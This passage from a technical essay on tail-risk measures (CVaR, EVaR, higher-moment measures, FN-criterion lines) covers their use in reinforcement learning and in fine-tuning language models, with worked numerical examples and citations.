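A team that wants CVaR at 5% to be at most 20 can therefore require an expected squared loss of at most 0.05 × 20² = 20. This requirement is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since it rejects B, which has a CVaR of exactly 20. A limit on CVaR does not limit expected squared loss in return. A controller that loses 10,000 with probability 0.0001 also has a CVaR of 20, but its expected squared loss is 10,000.

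The main advantage of the steeper penalty is further out in the tail. If the expected squared loss is at most 10, CVaR is at most 14.1 at 5%, 31.6 at 1% and 100 at 0.1%. If the team knows only that CVaR at 5% is at most 14.1, the controller could still lose 707 in one run in a thousand and nothing otherwise, which would make its CVaR at 0.1% equal to 707. When the penalty is the loss raised to the power p, a limit on the expected penalty gives a bound on CVaR at level α that grows only like the p-th root of 1/α.

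### Entropic value at risk

An exponential penalty, e^(λx), gives the bound

CVaR_α(X) ≤ (1/λ)·log( E[e^(λX)]/α ),

which is the entropic measure plus log(1/α)/λ. At λ = 0.05 and α = 5%, the added term alone is 59.9, and the bounds are 61 for A, 78 for B and 63 for C. They are poor for A and C, but the inequality holds for every positive λ, so the designer can pick the best λ for each policy. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced the resulting measure:

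EVaR_α(X) = the infimum over λ > 0 of (1/λ)·log( E[e^(λX)]/α ).

The tightest bound is 10 for A, 76.8 for B and 30 for C. The best λ for B is about 0.058. For A and C, the bound keeps falling toward the size of the failure as λ grows.

Ahmadi-Javid derived EVaR from Chernoff's inequality, which states that P(X ≥ x) is at most e^(−λx)·E[e^(λX)]. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for x gives the expression above, so EVaR is the tightest upper bound on VaR that the inequality can provide. EVaR is also coherent, unlike the entropic measure with a fixed λ. If every loss doubles, the best λ halves and EVaR doubles.

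EVaR's risk envelope consists of all densities whose relative entropy D(Q, P) is at most log(1/α), which is about 3 at a tail fraction of 5%. CVaR limits the factor on each outcome, whereas EVaR limits only an average of its logarithm, so very rare outcomes can receive larger factors. For B, the worst-case density raises the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.768. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this density is proportional to e^(λX), where λ is the multiplier on the entropy constraint. This is the Esscher density again, but with a λ that depends on the policy.

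Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, point out that for continuous distributions EVaR is strictly monotone, while CVaR is not. Reducing harm therefore lowers EVaR even if only runs outside the worst 5% improve. Strict monotonicity can fail for discrete losses. For example, A has the same EVaR, 10, as a controller that loses 10 in every run.

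EVaR can also be easier to calculate than CVaR. If a loss is the sum of many independent parts, E[e^(λX)] is a product with one factor for each part, while CVaR requires the distribution of the sum. Ahmadi-Javid shows that a broad class of optimisation problems can be solved efficiently with EVaR but not with CVaR.

### Higher-moment measures

A threshold can do for a power penalty what the choice of λ does for an exponential one. Since X is at most t + (X − t)₊, applying the bound to the excess (X − t)₊ gives another bound on CVaR for each t. The lowest of these is

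min over t of { t + c·( E[(X − t)₊^p] )^(1/p) }, with c = α^(−1/p).

*Higher moment coherent risk measures* (Krokhmal, 2007) introduced this family, which includes CVaR as the case p = 1. Adding a constant to the loss moves the best threshold by the same amount, so the measure is translation invariant. Taking the p-th root makes it positively homogeneous, and Minkowski's inequality implies that it is subadditive.

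Bonalli, Bonnet-Weill and Pfeiffer (2025), in *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport*, prove that for p > 1 the risk envelope consists of the densities q with

( E[q^r] )^(1/r) ≤ c, where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

One half of the proof is Hölder's inequality. For every such density and every t,

E[qX] ≤ t + E[q·(X − t)₊] ≤ t + c·( E[(X − t)₊^p] )^(1/p).

For p = 2, r is also 2, so the envelope limits the root mean square of the density. With c = √20, the measure is 10 for A, 44.4 for B and 30 for C. If the best threshold is below every possible loss, as it is for B, the measure with p = 2 equals the mean plus √(c² − 1) standard deviations.

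Krokhmal's definition has c = 1/α instead of α^(−1/p), which makes the measure much stricter at the same tail fraction. At p = 2 and α = 5%, c is 20, and the measure equals the worst possible loss for all three controllers. Kouri (2019) proves in *Higher-Moment Buffered Probability* that this happens whenever the worst loss has a probability of at least α^p, here 0.0025. Krokhmal's measure with p = 2 at 5% is an upper bound on CVaR at 0.25%. *The conditional higher moment risk measure* (2026) calls the exponent a risk-aversion parameter and says that the level governs which part of the tail counts, but with Krokhmal's scaling, raising the exponent also acts like reducing the tail fraction.

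Kouri has a practical reason to prefer exponents above 1. They remove the kink in the hinge, and methods for functions without kinks need fewer steps, which matters when each evaluation requires a computationally intensive simulation.

With c = α^(−1/p), CVaR, the measure with p = 2 and EVaR each require a different summary of q to be at most 1/α. For CVaR it is the maximum of q, for the measure with p = 2 it is the mean of q under Q (because E_Q[q] = E[q²]), and for EVaR it is the geometric mean of q under Q. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, which never exceeds the maximum, so EVaR's envelope contains that of the measure with p = 2, which contains CVaR's. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) connects CVaR and EVaR continuously using Rényi entropies, a family of measures of how far Q departs from P.

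| Failure | CVaR at 5% | Higher-moment measure, p = 2, c = √20 | EVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 with probability 0.1 (A) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 with probability 0.05 (C) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 with probability 0.01 (B) | 20 | 44.4 | 76.8 |
| 1,000 with probability 0.001 | 20 | 139 | 534 |
| 10,000 with probability 0.0001 | 20 | 437 | 3,982 |

All the controllers except C have a mean loss of 1. A coherent measure can therefore penalize rare catastrophes far more heavily than the expectile with k = 19 does. The increase comes from rarity, because doubling a loss at the same probability only doubles the measure.

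Like CVaR, EVaR gives no weight to failures that have zero probability under the model. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* therefore develops a counterpart based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes. This counterpart can give weight to outcomes that the model excludes.

### Heavy tails

All the losses in these examples have a maximum. Suppose instead that the loss has a Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. The number a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The expected penalty is

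E[X^p] = ∫ x^p · a·x^(−a−1) dx, taken from 1 to infinity,

which equals a/(a − p) if p is below a and is infinite otherwise. An exponential penalty grows faster than any power, so its expected value is infinite for every a. CVaR is finite whenever a is above 1, and equals a/(a − 1) times the VaR, α^(−1/a).

At a = 1.5, the mean is 3 and CVaR at 5% is 22.1, but the expected squared loss is infinite. It would still be infinite if an engineer made every loss a million times smaller, so it cannot be used to detect that the controller has improved. The coherent measures in the last table have the same problem. The higher-moment measure of order p requires a finite E[X^p]. EVaR requires E[e^(λX)] to be finite for some positive λ, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) defines it only for losses where this holds for every positive λ.

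The harm from a real accident has a maximum, if only because the population is finite. With losses capped at M and a = 1.5, the expected squared loss is 4√M − 3. Raising the cap from one million to 100 million increases the expected squared loss about tenfold, from 3,997 to 39,997, while CVaR at 5% rises only from 22.06 to 22.10. Someone who believes that squared harm is the right measure can accept this, because on that view the largest accidents matter most. But her comparison of two policies may then depend mainly on her guess about the largest possible accident.

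### Estimates from samples

A tester always gets a finite average from a finite number of runs, even if the true expected penalty is infinite. For the uncapped Pareto loss with a = 1.5, the average squared loss grows roughly as the cube root of the number of runs, so a thousand times as much testing typically makes it ten times as large. The comparison between two controllers then depends on which one happened to have the larger worst run. The CVaR estimate does converge, but slowly. Reducing its error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many runs, instead of the usual hundred times. The usual rate requires a > 2 for CVaR and a > 4 for the squared penalty.

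Steep penalties are hard to estimate even when tails are light. Suppose losses have an exponential distribution and the tester wants a relative standard error of 10%. She needs 100 runs for the mean, about 240 for CVaR at 5%, 500 for the expected squared loss, 6,900 for the expected fourth power and about 18 million for the expected tenth power.

*Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (Qiu, Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in training quantum circuits with an exponential penalty. A steeper penalty (larger λ) can strengthen the gradient where the ordinary mean is nearly flat, but the number of measurements required grows exponentially with λ. In the paper's simulations, moderate values of λ could improve performance, but large fixed values made it worse.

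This difference also appears in what statistical methods assume about the losses. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025), which studies how to find the option with the best EVaR by sampling, assumes outcomes between 0 and 1. Its counterpart for CVaR, *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020), covers a class of distributions on the whole real line.

*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) gives upper bounds from small samples, and in one example computes a bound on EVaR at 10% from 20 samples. Twenty runs of B contain no failure with probability 0.82, and a sample without failures looks the same whether the loss from a failure is 100 or a million. Any reliable bound from so few runs therefore needs an assumption about losses larger than those in the sample.

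A tester who doubts her estimated probabilities can reduce the tail fraction α instead of choosing a steeper penalty. Ni and Lai show that if the true probability of each outcome may be up to K times the estimate, the worst-case CVaR at α equals the CVaR at α/K under the estimated probabilities. For B with K = 2, this is the CVaR at 2.5%, which is 40. Doubling B's failure probability and keeping α at 5% gives the same number.

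### Criteria for accidents with many deaths

Safety regulators also have to choose an exponent when they judge accidents that could kill many people at once. An FN-curve shows F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents with at least n deaths, on logarithmic scales. The regulator draws a criterion line, F = L/n^s, and a system fails if its curve rises above the line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* defines such a criterion by its base point L, its slope s and its cut-offs. Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that every point on the line has the same product of frequency and deaths when s = 1. At s = 2, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

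A criterion line is weaker than a limit on an expected penalty with the same exponent. If accidents with n deaths carry a penalty of n^s and the yearly expected penalty is at most L, then F(n)·n^s is at most L for every n, so the system's curve never goes above the line. But a system can meet the criterion line and still exceed the penalty limit. For example, when s = 1, a system with only one kind of accident, at a point on the line, causes L expected deaths a year. A system whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths also meets the criterion, but causes about 7.5 times as many.

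*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the argument. Whether a system meets the criterion depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it most, not on the rest of the distribution. The result for two systems together can also differ from the result for each separately.

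Their counterexample uses the losses of A and B. One system has an accident with 10 deaths 0.1 times a year, and the other has one with 100 deaths 0.01 times a year. Each just reaches the line 1/n. The line for both systems together is 2/n, and the combined curve reaches at most 55% of it because the two systems reach their own lines at different numbers of deaths. If both frequencies were 50% higher, each system would fail on its own, but together they would pass, reaching only 82.5% of the combined line.

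Evans and Verlander call such criteria "incoherent" in the decision-theory sense, which is unrelated to the four axioms. Their objection also applies to CVaR, which errs in the opposite direction. For example, a coin flip between two policies that each have a CVaR of 20 can have a CVaR of 28. Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, which is an expected penalty, and this avoids both problems. The regulator still has to decide how steep the penalty should be.

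The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) eventually preferred an exponent of 1 for chemical sites. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it later withdrew, describes tools that calculate both the expected number of deaths and a "risk integral", which gives extra weight to larger accidents. The guidance tells inspectors to rely on expected deaths because researchers had recently questioned explicit aversion to larger accidents.

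The guidance instead applies caution to how much operators must spend on safety. An operator must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises as the risk approaches the intolerable level. HSE mentions a suggested maximum ratio of 10 and a value of about £1.65 million for each death avoided, in 2008 prices. Near the intolerable level, an operator might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million per expected death avoided, whether the deaths would occur in one accident or in many.

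## Applying the weight to single steps or to whole runs

The designer of a learning controller has to decide whether to apply the severity weight to the harm at each step or to the total harm of a run. Most learning algorithms give the controller a penalty at each step and minimise the expected sum of these penalties, whereas a designer who uses CVaR usually cares about the total harm of the run. A steep penalty on each step and a steep penalty on the total can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

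Suppose that after a fault, a gradual policy loses 1 in each of the next ten steps, while an abrupt policy loses 5 in one step and nothing afterwards.

| Score after the fault | Gradual policy | Abrupt policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total loss | 10 | 5 |
| Sum of the squared step losses | 10 | 25 |
| Square of the total loss | 100 | 25 |

Squaring each step makes the gradual policy look better, although it does twice as much harm. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If the controller's sensors report five times as often, the loss of 5 may be recorded as five losses of 1, and its squared penalty falls from 25 to 5. A learning algorithm can also lower its penalty by spreading harm over more steps, even if the total harm grows.

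Penalising each step is reasonable if the harm in each step is a separate event. A designer who thinks one accident with five injuries is worse than ten accidents with one injury each can represent that view by squaring the loss at each step. Squared step losses do not represent her view if the losses accumulate, as when one patient receives all ten doses of a harmful drug.

### What step penalties can express

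In general, no choice of step penalties adds up to the square of the total, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They study step rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and they multiply the reward at step n by γⁿ before adding. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

Their Theorem 2 applies equally to penalties. Let G₁ and G₂ be the discounted totals under two different step penalties. If γ is at least 0.5, and G₁ and G₂ put all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

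G₁ = a + b·G₂ for some constant a and some b > 0.

For losses that are never negative, squaring the total doesn't change how the sequences are ranked. So if step penalties added up to the squared total, that square would have to be a straight-line function of the total, which is impossible unless every sequence has the same total. The theorem also rules out the exponential, power and logarithmic functions that economists use to model risk aversion.

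The condition on γ allows a sequence to mix two step penalties in any proportion. With γ = 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If some steps carry the largest penalty and the rest carry the smallest, the largest can have any share of the total weight, just as binary digits can express any number between 0 and 2. A third penalty, repeated forever, therefore ties with some mixture of the largest and the smallest. A second set of penalties that ranks sequences in the same order must keep this tie, so the third penalty lies the same proportion of the way from the smallest to the largest on both scales. The two scales can therefore differ only in their unit and zero point. Skalse and Abate's proof is geometric, but it uses the same mixtures.

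They leave open whether the theorem needs a condition on γ, but it does need some condition. At γ = 0.1, step penalties of 0, 1 and 2 order all sequences the same way as penalties of 0, 1 and 3, because the first step at which two sequences differ outweighs everything after it. The exact limit matters little in practice, since γ is typically at least 0.9.

The theorem does not cover the hinge penalty, which makes all totals below the threshold tie and so does not keep the order. But the reason that Skalse and Abate give for the theorem applies to the hinge too. When a controller minimises a sum of step penalties, the penalties it has already received are a constant that no later action can change, so some optimal policy depends only on the current state. When the penalty applies to the total, the past matters. A controller that is 10 below the threshold can lose another 5 at no cost, while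 one that has reached the threshold pays for every further unit. (The duality by which Rosas and colleagues move risk aversion into values has the same limitation, because it changes the value of a whole course of events.)

Skalse and Abate describe an exception in which the states form a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, and a run ends when it reaches the end of a branch. The final state then determines the whole history, so the designer can give each history any penalty she likes by attaching it to the final state. But she needs a detailed model of the environment to do this, which reinforcement learning is meant to make unnecessary, and the penalties would not lead to the same behaviour in a different environment.

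A designer can also make any single policy optimal, if it always takes the same action in the same state, by giving a penalty of 0 to the action it takes in each state and a penalty of 1 to every other action. But she must already know the policy, which is even more demanding than knowing the best policy's VaR before choosing a hinge. Skalse and Abate add that algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in complex problems, so the penalties must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

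### Adding the running loss to the state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that a controller needs only one additional number to minimise CVaR of the total. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, restate the method for runs of a fixed length. In terms of losses, it works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a threshold t, which becomes the controller's starting budget b.
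2. After each step, the controller subtracts the loss in that step from b, so b is always the harm it can still do before the total exceeds t.
3. The penalty is zero until the end of the run. It then equals the amount by which the total exceeds t, which is (−b)₊.
4. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm finds the best action for each combination of state and budget.
5. The designer repeats the calculation for other values of t and chooses the one that minimises t plus the expected final penalty divided by α.

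The last step uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For each t, the problem is an ordinary one with an expected penalty, so the controller only has to track the state and the budget. This repair is a version of the tree that takes less computation, because it treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same state with the same total loss.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend the method to other penalties on the excess over t. They also construct a small test problem in which every policy without this memory fails. In terms of losses, the first step adds a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the controller does. In the second step, a safe action adds 1, and a risky action adds 1.5 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. The tail fraction is 25%.

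| Action in the second step | Total loss | CVaR at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | 1 or 2, each with probability 1/2 | 2 |
| Always risky | 0 (3/8), 1 (3/8), 1.5 (1/8) or 2.5 (1/8) | 2 |
| Risky after a loss of 1, otherwise safe | 1 (7/8) or 2.5 (1/8) | 1.75 |

(With the rewards Wang and colleagues use, the best CVaR is 0.75, and policies without memory reach only 0.5.) Choosing between the two actions at random does not help, because a controller that ignores the first loss has a CVaR of at least 2 whatever probabilities it uses.

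With the budget and a threshold of t = 1, the controller finds the best policy. If the first step causes no loss, the budget is still 1. The controller then chooses the safe action, which causes no excess, over the risky one, which causes an expected excess of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the first step causes a loss of 1, the budget is 0 and any further loss is excess. The controller then chooses the risky action, because its expected excess is 0.375 and the safe action's is 1. Half of the runs start with a loss of 1, so the score is 1 + 0.5 × 0.375/0.25 = 1.75, which is the policy's CVaR.

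Because the budget follows a known rule, a learning algorithm that uses this repair has to learn only how the original environment behaves. Wang and colleagues use this to turn standard algorithms into algorithms for CVaR. One version uses an optimistic algorithm, which explores by assuming that unfamiliar actions are good. It estimates the best achievable result for every starting budget and begins each run with the most promising budget. Apart from small errors, its total gap from the best CVaR is at most 1/α times the bound that the standard algorithm guarantees for ordinary penalties, or 20 times that bound when the tail fraction α is 5%.

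The other version uses policy gradients, which have no systematic way of exploring, so it trains from randomly chosen starting budgets. Its guarantee requires the total to take only finitely many values and weakens as their number grows. Earlier gradient methods for CVaR are guaranteed only to reach a local optimum eventually, whereas this version has a bound on how far its policy is from the best one after a finite number of rounds.

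Wang and colleagues ran both versions ten times on the test problem. In terms of losses, the average CVaR at 25% was 1.75 for the optimistic version and 1.79 for the gradient version, against 2 for the best policy without memory. At a tail fraction of 50%, both averaged 1.38, against 1.5. When they trained neural networks instead, the networks first settled on a policy that ignored the first loss, after about 2,000 steps, and found the best policy only after about 8,000, so stopping at the first plateau would have missed the benefit of memory. The problem has only two steps, so these experiments confirm the theory but don't show how well the method works in a large environment.

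Under the exponential penalty, a policy does not need to remember the losses so far, because they multiply the expected penalty of every available action by the same factor. A wrong threshold does not affect the ranking of actions for the same reason. In the test problem, the best memoryless policy, which always takes the risky action, was optimal for both exponential penalties that Wang and colleagues tried.

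### Plans that reverse midway

The best plan in the test problem takes the risky action after a first loss of 1. Suppose the first step costs 1, and the designer then recalculates CVaR at 25% for the rest of the run. The risky action now has a CVaR of 1.5 and the safe action a CVaR of 1, so she abandons the plan and takes the safe action, even though she chose the plan using the same measure. A designer who always recalculates this way ends up with the policy that is always safe, and the CVaR of her total loss is 2, compared with 1.75 for the original plan.

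The two calculations use different tails. At the start, the tail is the worst quarter of all runs. After a loss of 1 on the first step, it is the worst quarter of the runs that began with that loss. These make up only an eighth of all runs, and the risky action goes wrong in all of them. Economists call such behaviour time-inconsistent. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, note that it can occur whenever a designer applies a risk measure to the total.

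A designer who keeps the original budget avoids this problem. After a first loss of 1, the remaining budget is 0, and the risky action is still better because its expected excess is lower. With t fixed, she minimises an ordinary expected penalty, so the rest of an optimal plan stays optimal at every point in the run. The reversal happens only if she ignores the harm already done and sets a new threshold. However, Mortensen and Talebi point out that a policy chosen for its total risk may enter high-risk states along the way, which may be unacceptable in safety-critical work.

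The alternative is to apply the measure at every step. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the losses in three steps, the nested CVaR is

CVaR( x₁ + CVaR( x₂ + CVaR(x₃) ) ),

where each inner CVaR uses the probabilities that hold once the controller has reached that step. The algorithm calculates it backwards from the end, and at each step it uses the same measure that the designer would use if she stopped there. She therefore never has a reason to reverse the plan, and the controller needs to know only its current state. In the test problem, the nested measure prefers the safe action after either first loss, for a score of 2. The plan with the best total CVaR has a nested score of 2.5.

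In 2023, Wang and colleagues called the nested measure more conservative, and over many steps it can be extremely so. For example, a controller that loses 1 with probability 0.05 in each of ten independent steps has a nested CVaR of 10 at a tail fraction of 5%. That is the loss if all ten steps go wrong, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion. CVaR of the total is only about 2.3. The gap arises because CVaR of the total can raise the probability of a run by a factor of at most 20, while the nested measure can apply a factor of 20 at every step, or about 10 trillion over ten steps.

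| Situation | CVaR of the total at 5% | CVaR at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten steps, each losing 1 with probability 0.05 | 2.3 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| B, if its failure requires two events in turn | 20 | 100 |
| B, after a possible earthquake | 99.2 | 84 |
| C, after a possible earthquake | 86 | 86 |

The third row shows that the nested score depends on when the controller receives information. Suppose B fails only if two independent events occur, each with probability 0.1. The total loss has the same distribution as before, but if the controller observes the first event before the second, the nested measure can raise each event's probability to 1 in turn, and the score rises from 20 to 100. A designer who divides the same process into more steps may therefore get a very different score.

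The last two rows return to the example with earthquakes in 4% of runs. The nested score is 0.8 × 100 plus 0.2 times the controller's own CVaR, which gives 84 for B and 86 for C. B therefore keeps the lead over C that it loses under CVaR of the total. B's nested score is also lower than its total CVaR. The tail of the total can include every earthquake and nearly all of B's failures. The nested measure first evaluates the runs without an earthquake separately, and B's failures are rare enough among them that the tail also includes harmless runs. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nested measures can be either too cautious or too risky, and the table contains examples of both.

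A designer can avoid choosing between the two approaches only by giving up CVaR. Kupper and Schachermayer proved that, among translation-invariant measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss, essentially only the entropic measures give the same result whether they are applied to the total loss or step by step. Of these, only the two limiting cases, the mean and the worst possible loss, are coherent.

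### How much data the tail requires

Both approaches need more data than minimising the mean. For CVaR of the total, with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a lower bound proved by Wang and colleagues in 2023 implies that any algorithm needs a number of runs at least proportional to 1/(αε²), where α is the tail fraction, to bring its average gap from the best CVaR during learning below ε. The bound is 20 times as large at α = 0.05 as at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. They also gave an algorithm that reaches this rate if the totals have a continuous distribution whose density does not fall too low.

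Mortensen and Talebi study the nested measure, assuming that the algorithm can use a simulator to try any action in any state. Their method tries each action the same number of times in every state, estimates the probabilities of what happens next, and calculates the best policy for the estimated model. For CVaR, the number of samples that guarantees a good policy grows with 1/α² and with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. An earlier analysis for CVaR alone reduced the sixth power to the fourth, but the new result covers all optimized certainty equivalents with a finite penalty.

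They also state that, for CVaR, the number of samples every algorithm needs grows with 1/α². This seems too pessimistic. If a failure costs L and occurs with probability p below α, its CVaR is pL/α. After N samples, the typical error in the estimate of p is about √(p/N), which is at most √(α/N), so the error in CVaR is at most about L/√(αN). N therefore only needs to grow with 1/α for a given accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the estimate at each state of a larger problem, and an older lower bound that Mortensen and Talebi cite also grows with 1/α.

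The result about the worst possible loss is more secure. No algorithm can learn to minimise that loss with any fixed number of samples. For example, a controller that never fails and one that fails once in a million runs have a 99.9% chance of looking identical in 1,000 runs, even though their worst losses may be 0 and 100. Their CVaR at 5% is almost the same, so confusing them matters little to a designer who uses CVaR.

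The losses may also be unreliable. Designers who cannot write down a loss function often ask people which of two runs they prefer and estimate the losses from the answers. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, suppose that after each run a person compares it with a fixed reference run, and that an adversary can reverse at most C of the answers over K runs. The algorithm assumes that the loss of a run is the sum of its step losses, estimates the step losses from the comparisons, and minimises CVaR of the total with a running budget.

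A flipped answer does the most damage when it concerns a kind of run that the algorithm has rarely seen, because there are few honest answers to outweigh it. Ni and Lai therefore reduce the weight of a comparison when the algorithm is very uncertain about that kind of run. When the algorithm knows how the environment behaves, their bound on the total gap from the best CVaR grows in proportion to

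√(K/α) + C/α,

if one leaves out logarithms and factors that do not depend on K, α or C. The first term comes from the ordinary noise in honest answers and the second from the flipped ones. A smaller tail fraction increases the second term faster because a reweighting in CVaR's envelope can multiply the probability of a single run by 1/α, while its average over all runs is always 1. At a tail fraction of 5%, the factor is about 4.5 for honest noise and 20 for flipped answers.

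Ni and Lai tested the method in a simulated problem with two steps and nine possible controllers, at a tail fraction of 20%. The adversary flipped 20 of the 6,000 answers, using four strategies. The method's total gap from the best CVaR was between 2,603 and 2,700, about half that of a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally (5,367 to 5,505). When the algorithms also had to learn how the environment behaves, the gaps were about 3,600 and 6,000. A third version, which ignored the possibility of corruption, had a smaller gap than Ni and Lai's method in some cases, so protection against corruption can worsen performance, at least over 6,000 runs. However, the third version's stated range of uncertainty no longer contained the true losses once the adversary could flip enough answers. In the simpler setting, the range held in 80% of trials with 60 flips and in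 none with 80.

### Language models

A language model also acts in steps, writing an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But its trainers usually score the whole answer, so they have no step losses to add and can apply a penalty or a risk measure directly to the score. The state is the text written so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This gives the problem the tree shape of Skalse and Abate's exception, so the model does not need a separate running budget.

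Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues used CVaR for safety in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They trained models, small by current standards, to continue a text without becoming negative or toxic. Training began with all the continuations in a batch and gradually concentrated on those with the worst scores. They reported that these models avoided toxic output better than models trained on the average score and still did their tasks well.

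In this kind of training, the tail is a share of all prompt-answer pairs, so it depends on which prompts the trainers include. If 4% of the prompts lead to a very toxic answer whatever the model does, they have the same effect as the earthquakes. At a tail fraction of 5%, those answers fill most of the tail, so training compares policies mainly by their worst 1% of answers to the other prompts.

More recently, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used similar weights in *RiskPO* for a different purpose, to keep the model exploring during training. They believed they were the first to put a risk measure into the training objective, although Chaudhary and colleagues had done so a year earlier. They train models on mathematics and programming problems, where an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question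 and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. Training also tends to make the model overconfident early on, so it soon stops trying other approaches.

Applying CVaR to single answers would not help much, because all wrong answers score 0 and the gradient can vanish, as it does for A. Ren and colleagues therefore group several questions into a bundle and score each bundle by its number of correct answers. They weight the worst α share of bundles by 1 + ω, the rest of the worst β share by 1, and the remaining bundles by 0.

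For example, if α is 20%, β is 80% and ω is 1, the worst fifth of the bundles counts double and the best fifth is ignored. These weights form a spectrum that never decreases as losses grow, so the objective is a coherent risk measure. With these values, it is a mixture of CVaR at a tail fraction of 80%, weighted 80%, and CVaR at a tail fraction of 20%, weighted 20%. With other settings, it is a multiple of such a mixture.

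Ren and colleagues measure exploration by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers. They show that after a small training step, entropy changes by approximately

−η · covariance of (log-probability of an answer, advantage of the answer),

where η is the size of the step and the advantage is the signal that makes an answer more or less likely. If the answers that the model already prefers also have the highest advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Giving all the best bundles the same advantage weakens this link, and Ren and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that risk-averse weights slow the fall in entropy.

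The bundles also produce a crude signal for questions that the model always gets wrong. Ren and colleagues assign answers to bundles at random, so all the wrong answers to such a question receive the same advantage on average. Training can make all of them less likely and leave more probability for answers that the model has not tried, but it cannot favor the wrong answers that were closest to being right.

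In their experiments, the method outperformed GRPO in mathematics, programming and problems that combine text and images. It improved the share of questions that the model solves at the first attempt and the share that it solves at least once in several attempts, both of which are averages over questions. Ren and colleagues weight the tail during training because it helps the model learn, and judge the model by its mean performance, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues wanted a better tail for its own sake. The results give no information about rare harmful answers, because the checker scores every wrong answer 0, however much damage it would do.
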